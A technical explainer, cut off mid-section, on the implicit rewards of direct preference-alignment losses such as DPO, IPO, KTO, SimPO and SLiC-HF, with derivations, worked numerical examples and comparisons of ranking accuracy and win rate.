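# The implicit rewards of direct alignment objectives: DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and their relatives

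## Background: how a preference loss turns a language model into a scorer

Late in its training, a language model usually learns from human preferences. People, or models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response they chose. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model, a second network that gives each response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct alignment objectives are loss functions that train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without the second network. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023).

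If that is right, which number is the reward, and can it be used to score responses the model has never seen? DPO's reward compares the probability the model gives a response with the probability an earlier copy of the model gives it. Later objectives use other numbers, some of which need no earlier copy. All of these numbers are called implicit rewards, or simply scores, and all are computed from the probabilities the model assigns to text.

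### Preference pairs and log-probabilities

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). The label may come from one rater or several. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) noted that most datasets of the time relied on a single rater or published only the majority label, so a near tie and a unanimous choice usually look the same in the data.

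A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole response is the product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$, called the policy, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Multiplying hundreds of token probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02 and a log-probability of about −3.9. An extra token can never raise this sum, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities regardless of quality. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability, which is about −1.3 in this example.

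Before preference training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses by minimising $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ on each of them. A frozen copy of the resulting model commonly serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\rm ref}$. SFT alone does little to improve how the model ranks responses. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred responses only, the share of pairs in which the model gave the preferred response more probability did not rise significantly. They did not find this surprising, since such training carries no information about how the two responses compare.

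To get from comparisons to numbers, both RLHF and DPO use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two rewards fixes the chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 a 73% chance and a gap of 2 an 88% chance. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces $r$ directly. Training it minimises $-\log\sigma$ of the gap over the preference pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress that explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

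### From a reward to a policy and back

Suppose for now that the reward is known. The second step of RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution:

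$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

We can check this by solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by its exponentiated reward, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

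Nobody can compute that constant directly. The sum runs over every possible response, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give as the reason for rearranging the formula. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the solution backwards, as a formula for the reward that a given policy would be optimal for:

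$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the pairs by maximum likelihood:

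$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If training raises a response's log-probability from −50 to −47, the model becomes about twenty times as likely to write it, and with $\beta=0.1$ its implicit reward is 0.3.

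The identity is exact for $\pi^*$. For a trained network, it holds only to the extent that training succeeded, which requires raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, enough data to estimate their preferences, a network flexible enough to represent the optimum (the original derivation assumes an unrestricted class of policies) and an optimiser that finds it. A finite set of pairs constrains only the reward gaps within those pairs. Two policies can fit them equally well and rank new responses differently, so the derivation defines the implicit reward without showing how well it generalises.

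### What the cancellation costs

Removing $Z(x)$ makes DPO practical, but it also discards the information needed to compare rewards across prompts. Suppose two prompts each have only two possible responses, to which the reference model assigns equal probability, and let $\beta=1$. The true rewards are 3 and 1 for the first prompt, and −1 and −3 for the second. The gap is 2 for both prompts, so the optimal policy is the same, with 88% on the better response and 12% on the worse. The log-ratios are then 0.57 and −1.43 for either prompt. The worse response to the first prompt therefore scores lower than the better response to the second (−1.43 versus 0.57), even though its true reward is higher (1 versus −1).

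This follows from the preference data as much as from DPO. Bradley-Terry comparisons identify rewards only up to shifts that depend on the prompt (see the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding any function of $x$ to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs has the same freedom. DPO selects the one version of the reward for which $Z(x)=1$. By the rearrangement above, the discarded term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value that the KL-regularised objective can reach on that prompt, so DPO's reward omits how good the responses to a prompt can get.

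In practice, the score can be used to choose among several answers to the same question. The derivation does not justify using it to rank answers to different questions or to filter a dataset with a single cut-off.

### Score, loss and policy

The score, the loss applied to it and the trained model are three different things. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) separates the score from the loss. DPO and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) both use the log-ratio as the score, but DPO applies a logistic loss to the gap between two responses' scores, while IPO applies a squared loss. Both losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on this gap. Pointwise losses push each response's score up or down by itself, and they can use the same log-ratio. We therefore can't tell from a method's results alone whether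 the score or the loss is responsible.

The policy is a further matter, because a higher score does not mean a more probable response. Chen and colleagues derive the ratio that perfect training would reach when a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

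Suppose three quarters of raters prefer $y_w$, but the reference model is ten times as likely to write $y_l$. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The score gap is log 3, which $\sigma$ maps to 75%, so the score matches the raters' preferences exactly. Yet the policy still writes the rejected response more than three times as often as the preferred one. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor of 3 becomes $3^{10}$, about 59,000, and the policy writes the preferred response about 5,900 times as often as the rejected one.

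As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a policy can lower the DPO loss and score a pair correctly while still favouring the rejected response. They treat cases like the first as violations of an assumption they say is hidden in DPO's derivation, that the RLHF-optimal policy gives preferred responses more probability than rejected ones. But the derivation does not use this assumption, and by their own equations the RLHF-optimal policy can also favour the rejected response.

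In trained models, the two rankings disagree far more often than the theory requires. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs that the log-ratio ranked correctly, the average log-probability ranked the two responses the other way. Chen and colleagues compared the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B with the ideal policy given by their formula. By plain log-probability, the ideal policy would put the preferred response first in 99% of pairs (the median over a range of $\beta$), while Zephyr did so in 42%. Length accounts for some of the shortfall, since preferred responses are often longer, but Zephyr still reached only 54% with average log-probabilities.

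### Measuring a judge

Held-out ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs, none of them used in training, in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so a score that cannot tell responses apart gets 50%. The result depends on which score one tests, as four invented pairs make plain:

| Pair | Preferred: policy / reference log-prob. | Rejected: policy / reference log-prob. | Log-ratios | Log-ratio correct? | Log-probability correct? |
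|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 / −24 | −25 / −26 | +4 vs +1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | −48 / −50 | −31 / −30 | +2 vs −1 | yes | no |
| 3 | −40 / −37 | −42 / −41 | −3 vs −1 | no | yes |
| 4 | −15 / −16 | −12 / −13 | +1 vs +1 | tie | no |

The log-ratio has an accuracy of 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%, and the policy's own log-probability has an accuracy of 50%. The value of $\beta$ makes no difference, since it multiplies both scores. Papers use different names for these measures. Chen and colleagues call the one in the last column ranking accuracy and the log-ratio version reward accuracy.

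The measure doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores, and noisy labels limit how high it can go. When three out of four raters prefer the same response, even the true reward matches a single rater's vote only 75% of the time.

### Judge and training device

A score can be good at ranking unseen responses the way people would, and it can be good for training, meaning that a loss built on it produces a policy that writes better responses. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Ranking matters to someone who wants to use the score in place of a reward model, and researchers still test it in that role. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, reports a pairwise accuracy of 55% for the log-ratio of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B, against 70% for the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Usefulness for training is usually measured by the win rate, the share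 of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's.

Using an artificial task, Razin and colleagues showed that a model does not have to be able to write good answers for its log-ratio to identify them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on graphs paired with two orderings of the vertices, one of which traced a Hamiltonian cycle (a closed route that visits every vertex once). On unseen graphs the log-ratio picked out the true cycle in 99.3% of pairs, slightly ahead of an explicit reward model at 98.0%, but the same model never produced a correct cycle when asked for one. In their theory, a log-ratio can separate correct from incorrect responses by a fixed margin even if the total probability of correct responses has grown by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts near zero can stay there.

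Tang and colleagues report the opposite case in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Using the same loss function, they trained 770-million-parameter models either on a fixed set of preference pairs or on fresh pairs that the model generated during training. They then used each policy's log-ratios to classify the fixed pairs. Policies trained on the fixed set reached 60% to 70% accuracy, while those trained on fresh pairs stayed below 50% but had higher win rates. Among the runs on the fixed set, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. The accuracies were measured on pairs in the training set, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judges, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about unseen responses.

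Meng and colleagues measured held-out accuracy while varying the target margin, the score gap that their loss requires between the two responses. As the margin grew, accuracy kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 questions, rose at first and then fell. They nonetheless count SimPO's higher held-out accuracy among the reasons it produces better text than DPO. It may well be one, but in their own experiment higher accuracy did not always come with better text.

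## Scores measured against a reference model: DPO, IPO and KTO

DPO, IPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) all compute their losses from the log-ratio of a response, written $s_\theta(x,y)$, or $s$ for short. DPO and IPO apply a function to the gap $h$ between two responses' log-ratios, while KTO applies one to each log-ratio separately. The same formula scores all three trained models, so any difference in how they rank responses comes from how each loss changed the policy.

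Suppose that a share $p = 0.8$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and that training succeeds completely, with unlimited data and a network that can give each response any score. If DPO's coefficient $\beta$ and IPO's equivalent, $\tau$, are both 0.1, DPO would produce a gap of 13.9 between the two responses' scores, and IPO a gap of 3. KTO's gap would be infinite, even if only 51% of people preferred the first response.

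### DPO: the log-odds of the preference

Let $h$ be the first response's log-ratio minus the second's. A share $p$ of the labels favours the first response and the rest favour the second, so DPO's expected loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Its derivative with respect to $\beta h$ is $\sigma(\beta h)-p$. Setting this to zero gives

$$h_{\rm DPO}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

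The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that a person prefers the first response. At $p=0.8$ the odds are 4, their logarithm is 1.39, and dividing by 0.1 gives 13.9. The ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is then $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as large under the policy as under the reference model.

As $p$ approaches 1, the gap grows without limit. If everyone prefers the first response, every increase in $h$ lowers the loss, and only a policy that never generates the second response would minimise it. Changing $\beta$ does not help, because infinity divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite.

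### IPO's case against Bradley-Terry

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, starts from this infinity. The coefficient $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but its effect weakens as preferences become more certain and vanishes when they are unanimous.

Raters can also agree unanimously by chance. If 80% of people prefer a response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With a single label per pair, which is the usual case, every pair looks unanimous. A policy that fitted such data perfectly would assign zero probability to every rejected response, including those that many people like.

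RLHF uses the same Bradley-Terry model, yet it worked in practice. Azar and colleagues suggest that this is because explicit reward models underfit. Developers regularise them, so their rewards stay finite even when the ideal rewards are infinite, and the policy trained on those rewards stays closer to the reference model. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection, though Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can restore some of it.

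They trace the problem to the log-odds. Their general objective, called ΨPO, is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses came from, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, the best policy is the one RLHF and DPO aim for. But log-odds put great weight on near-certain preferences. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

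IPO takes $\Psi$ to be the identity function, so the first term is the policy's win rate against responses drawn from $\mu$. This is RLHF with $P(y\succ\mu)$ as the reward, the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. This reward requires no Bradley-Terry assumption and always lies between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's over-optimisation to an unbounded reward that can outweigh the KL term, which a bounded preference cannot do.

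### The IPO loss and its ideal gap

By the same algebra that links reward and policy in DPO, the optimal gap between any two responses is

$$s(y)-s(y')=\frac{P(y\succ\mu)-P(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

These win rates are unknown, but single labels can stand in for them. Azar and colleagues enter each labelled pair twice. With the winner first, the target for the gap is $1/\tau$; with the loser first, it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is smallest when the winner leads by half of $1/\tau$, and up to a constant it equals

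$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm IPO}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. To find the ideal gap for our divided public, return to $h$ as first minus second. Labels for the second response reverse the sign of the gap, so the expected loss is

$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

and its minimum is at

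$$h_{\rm IPO}=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\tau}$$

With $\tau=0.1$, this is 3 at $p=0.8$ and 5 at $p=1$. The extra factors in the policy are then about 20 and 148, compared with about a million and infinity for DPO. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either response and everyone prefers the first. IPO's ideal policy writes the first response 99.3% of the time with $\tau=0.1$ and 62% of the time with $\tau=1$. DPO's ideal policy always writes it, with either value of $\tau$.

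Azar and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with a handful of possible responses. In one, the dataset held three preferences: a over b, b over c, and a over c. They trained with each loss for 18,000 steps, at several values of $\tau$ and with ten random seeds. DPO always produced a policy that chose only a, while IPO's policy stayed near the uniform reference when $\tau$ was large. They left language models to later work, so these tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how much the overfitting matters in a large network trained for one or two passes over its data.

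IPO doesn't recover the right gap from a single label either. If 80% of raters prefer one response, the gap should be 3, but the loss sets a target of 5 when the single rater agrees with the majority and −5 when the rater doesn't. IPO improves on DPO by keeping this error bounded.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target margin for every pair, however close or clear-cut the choice was, whereas DPO's gap is supposed to match the true difference in reward. With repeated labels on the same pair, this is true of DPO, but IPO's gap also varies with $p$. With one label per pair, DPO's target is the same for every pair too, since it is always infinite. Overlapping pairs also make IPO's gaps differ. In the problem with a, b and c, no set of scores can give all three pairs a gap of 5, and the best compromise at $\tau=0.1$ is 3.3 between neighbours and 6.7 between a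 and c. Training a language model may produce similar compromises among pairs that resemble each other, though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Do DPO and IPO rank responses differently?

When there are three or more responses, the formula for IPO's gap depends on how often each one appears in the data, because a response's score is its win rate against the other responses in the dataset. The formula doesn't depend on these frequencies when there are only two responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimal policy as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model, so the effect of each can be seen separately.

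Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If all three responses are equally common in the data, B's average win rate is 60% and A's is 57% (counting a response against itself as a tie). B therefore gets the higher score even though most people prefer A to B. If A and B each make up 45% of the data and C makes up 10%, A's average win rate is 55.5% and B's is 49.5%, so A gets the higher score.

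One might expect DPO to behave differently here, but it doesn't. Take the derivative of DPO's expected loss with respect to one response's score, with pairs drawn independently from $\mu$. At the optimum,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(\beta s(y)-\beta s(y')\big)\big]=P(y\succ\mu)$$

The left side rises with $s(y)$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Whenever DPO has a finite optimum, its ideal scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as IPO's, whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, though the gaps between scores differ in size. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order, so any difference in accuracy between a DPO model and an IPO model trained on the same data comes from finite data, the network or the optimiser.

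This seems to conflict with the last experiment in the IPO paper. Azar and colleagues set up four responses with partly circular preferences and report that, at $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured the first, which they attribute to its 99% win rate against the second. However, if all pairs are equally common, the average win rates are 69% for the fourth response and 50% for the first, and both losses favour the fourth at their optima. The difference probably comes from how they sampled the pairs or how far training had progressed.

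### What a bounded gap leaves open

IPO limits how far apart training pushes two scores, which also limits how far it can correct the reference model. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy's log-probability gap under IPO is the reference model's gap plus a constant margin of $1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$ the margin is 5, which multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by about 148. If the reference model is a thousand times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss is still almost seven times as likely to write the rejected one, even though the scores rank the pair correctly.

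The loss also constrains only the difference between the two scores. Log-ratios of +3 and −2 give a gap of 5, but so do −20 and −25, where both responses have become far less likely than before training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that, in both DPO and IPO, controlling the ratio between two responses does not keep either one close to its reference probability.

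Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum, but the proof assumes that the dataset's responses cover everything the reference model can generate. In their counterexample, one of three possible responses never appears in the data. Infinitely many policies then minimise the loss, because the loss does not determine the probability of the missing response. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are missing from the data, so their scores depend on how the network generalises, as they do with DPO.

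### When software averages over tokens

The IPO score also differs between paper and software. The published loss uses the probability of the whole response, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. According to version 0.9.4 of *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for preference training in Hugging Face's open-source library TRL, the library averages over the response's tokens for IPO but sums over them for DPO. The page attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the paper's published formula does not include it.

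Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) observe that supervised training typically averages its loss over tokens, whereas the summed log-likelihoods in direct alignment losses depend on length. This is a reason to average the log-ratio too, but averaging produces a different score and can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of +10 and one of 20 tokens has +4. The longer response has the higher sum, but the shorter one has the higher average, at 0.2 per token compared with 0.1.

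Averaging also changes what $\tau$ means. At $\tau=0.1$ the target becomes a gap of 5 per token, or about 1,000 in total for responses of 200 tokens. Raising the preferred response's probability can produce only a small part of that gap, because no probability exceeds 1. If the reference model gives the preferred response's tokens an average log-probability of −1, the response's average log-ratio can't rise above +1, so the rejected response's would have to fall by at least 4 per token. The optimum also no longer solves the KL-regularised problem from which IPO started.

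The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* omits the remark about averaging. It equates its `beta` setting with IPO's $\tau$ and defines the logged reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response. Anyone comparing published IPO results therefore needs to know which version of the loss produced them, since the same $\tau$ can push the model much harder in one version than in another.

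### KTO: one response, one label

DPO and IPO both need two responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed KTO to use simpler feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, because it is cheaper and more plentiful. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label, desirable or undesirable. Labelling every preferred response desirable and every rejected one undesirable converts $n$ preference pairs into $2n$ examples. They call the assumption behind this conversion naive, since the rejected response in a close comparison may still be a good answer.

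The design borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In that theory people value an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, respond less and less to each further gain or loss, and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. KTO treats the log-ratio as the outcome and writes $z_0$ for the reference point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm KTO}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

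Training pushes the scores of desirable responses above $z_0$ and those of undesirable ones below it. The sigmoid replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which caused numerical problems during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO fits the same scheme, with the rejected response's score as the reference point for the preferred one.

In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio over everything the policy might write for the prompt, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Subtracting it is meant to prevent the policy from improving on the objective through a crude change that raises the scores of all its typical outputs together, since that also raises $z_0$. The policy has to raise the score of the desirable response relative to the rest.

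Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean generating many responses at every training step. KTO instead estimates it from the current batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.6, −0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, then $z_0$ is 0.3 for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues prefer mismatched responses because people often chose the matching ones as especially good or bad examples, which makes their log-ratios unusually large.

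The estimate is biased, and small batches make it noisy. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends at least four examples per step and warns that a large effective batch accumulated over several steps doesn't make up for a small batch at each step. When the reference model has already had SFT on the same desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say one can then fix $z_0$ at zero to save computation. When ranking answers to one prompt after training, the choice makes no difference, because subtracting the same $z_0$ from every score doesn't change their order.

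The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the paper's rule gives $\lambda_U=1$ and a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. Both weights default to 1, so gains and losses count equally, and KTO's standard settings leave out loss aversion, perhaps the best-known part of prospect theory.

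### KTO's ideal score

Suppose a share $q$ of people would label a response desirable, and write $u=\beta(s-z_0)$. Since $1-\sigma(-u)=\sigma(u)$, the expected loss for this response is

$$q\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(u))+(1-q)\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)=q\lambda_D+\big[(1-q)\lambda_U-q\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma(u)$$

With $z_0$ held fixed, this is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so its minimum is at one end. If the bracket is negative, the best $\sigma(u)$ is 1 and the ideal score is $+\infty$. If it is positive, the ideal score is $-\infty$. With equal weights the threshold is $q=1/2$, so the ideal score depends only on which label is more common, not on the size of the majority. Unequal weights move the threshold. With $\lambda_D=1.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$, the ideal score is $+\infty$ once more than 40% of a response's labels are desirable.

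For a preference pair split into two examples, the first response is desirable in a share $p$ of cases and the second in a share $1-p$. The ideal log-ratio gaps with $\beta=\tau=0.1$ and equal KTO weights are then as follows:

| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | undetermined |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | infinite |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | infinite |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | infinite |
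| 100% | infinite | 5 | infinite |

Ethayarajh and colleagues do not state this result, but it agrees with two that they prove. In a proof about contradictory labels, they derive the same expression, linear in the sigmoids of the two responses, and conclude that with equal weights each update raises the majority's choice relative to the minority's. They also prove that an example's influence on training approaches zero as its score moves far above or below $z_0$. Actual training therefore slows and stops at finite scores.

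Real training only partly meets the derivation's assumptions. One is that $z_0$ stays fixed. KTO doesn't differentiate through $z_0$, so it is fixed within an update, but it changes between updates. Suppose there are only two responses and the policy converges to always writing the first. Then $z_0$ approaches the first response's log-ratio, and the difference between them shrinks to zero. The gap between the two responses' log-ratios still grows without bound, because the second's keeps falling.

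The other assumption is that each score can move independently. But probabilities must sum to one, so several good responses to the same prompt end up dividing the probability among themselves. For small $\beta$, setting the derivative to zero gives each a share proportional to its frequency in the data times $2q-1$. Two equally common responses with 80% and 60% desirable labels would then get probabilities in the ratio 3 to 1. The probabilities of good responses therefore partly reflect how strongly people approve of them, but the comparison of a mostly good response with a mostly bad one does not.

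Stopping training early also preserves some of it. With equal weights, the push on a response is proportional to $2q-1$, so at the same score a response with $q=0.8$ moves three times as fast as one with $q=0.6$. If training stops before either saturates, the first will have the higher score. How large the scores get then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, while Hugging Face advises that it should typically not exceed $10^{-6}$ when $\beta=0.1$.

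### Noisy and unpaired labels

KTO's ideal score reveals little about the strength of a preference, but Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the loss on the grounds that real labels are noisy and contradictory. With $\beta=0.1$, a desirable response whose log-ratio lies 50 below $z_0$ has a gradient weight of about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for one at the reference point. DPO gives a pair that is wrong by the same amount a weight of 0.99, close to its maximum. KTO therefore nearly ignores such an example, which helps if the label is a mistake, whereas DPO pushes strongly to fit it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO also passes over correct but difficult examples. They expect DPO to do better when preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are not.

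Their result on contradictory labels concerns the policy. If the reference model gives the minority's choice a much higher probability, DPO's ideal policy can still do so, while KTO keeps moving the policy towards the majority's choice. But as they note, DPO's log-ratio already ranks the majority's choice first in this case. KTO therefore has no advantage here when the score is used as a judge, and its ideal gap is less informative than DPO's.

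The evidence that KTO can do without pairs is better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still outperformed its DPO counterpart. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, keeping only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's own in 63% of comparisons, against 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The error margins are nearly four points either way, so the result is weak evidence that KTO is better, but it does show KTO matching DPO on far less data. When KTO used all the data, its answers won 65% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 73% of those judged by human raters. DPO's answers won 62% of the human-judged comparisons.

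The log-ratio stays the same throughout the paper's ablations, so they also show how much the curve alone can matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same SFT model on UltraFeedback with each method and measured 40.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. Fixing $z_0$ at zero lowered KTO's result to 49.5%. Separately, replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$ lowered it to 42.5% on this model and dataset, even though that change gives the loss a finite and more informative ideal score, the log-odds of a desirable label.

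## Scores without a reference model: SimPO, ORPO and likelihood losses

Computing a log-ratio requires running both the policy and the frozen reference model on every response. Several objectives score a response with the policy's probabilities alone. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, estimate that the reference model doubles the memory and processing time of training. Meng and colleagues measured a smaller saving with SimPO, which ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. They note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model in a separate pass.

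Dropping the reference also changes what the score measures. For example, suppose a preferred response of 50 tokens has a log-probability of −60 under the policy and −70 under the reference, while a rejected response of 20 tokens has −22 and −20. Training has made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so the log-ratio ranks the pair correctly, at +10 against −2, but every reference-free score below ranks the rejected response higher.

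### Sums, averages and odds

The simplest reference-free score is the log-probability of the whole response. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. The name stands for Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, and the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\rm ref}\mid x)$$

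The first term is a hinge loss, which pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a constant gradient until the preferred response leads by the target margin $\delta$. The second term is ordinary SFT on a target $y_{\rm ref}$, either the summary from the original SFT data or the best of several that the model generated. It keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the model. Later papers also use the name SLiC-HF for variants of this loss. Meng and colleagues apply the SFT term to the preferred response. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), a framework that sorts these objectives by their components, describes SLiC-HF as a hinge loss on log-ratios rather than log-probabilities.

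Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues designed for machine translation, also uses the summed log-probability. It replaces the hinge with DPO's logistic loss and adds SFT on the preferred response:

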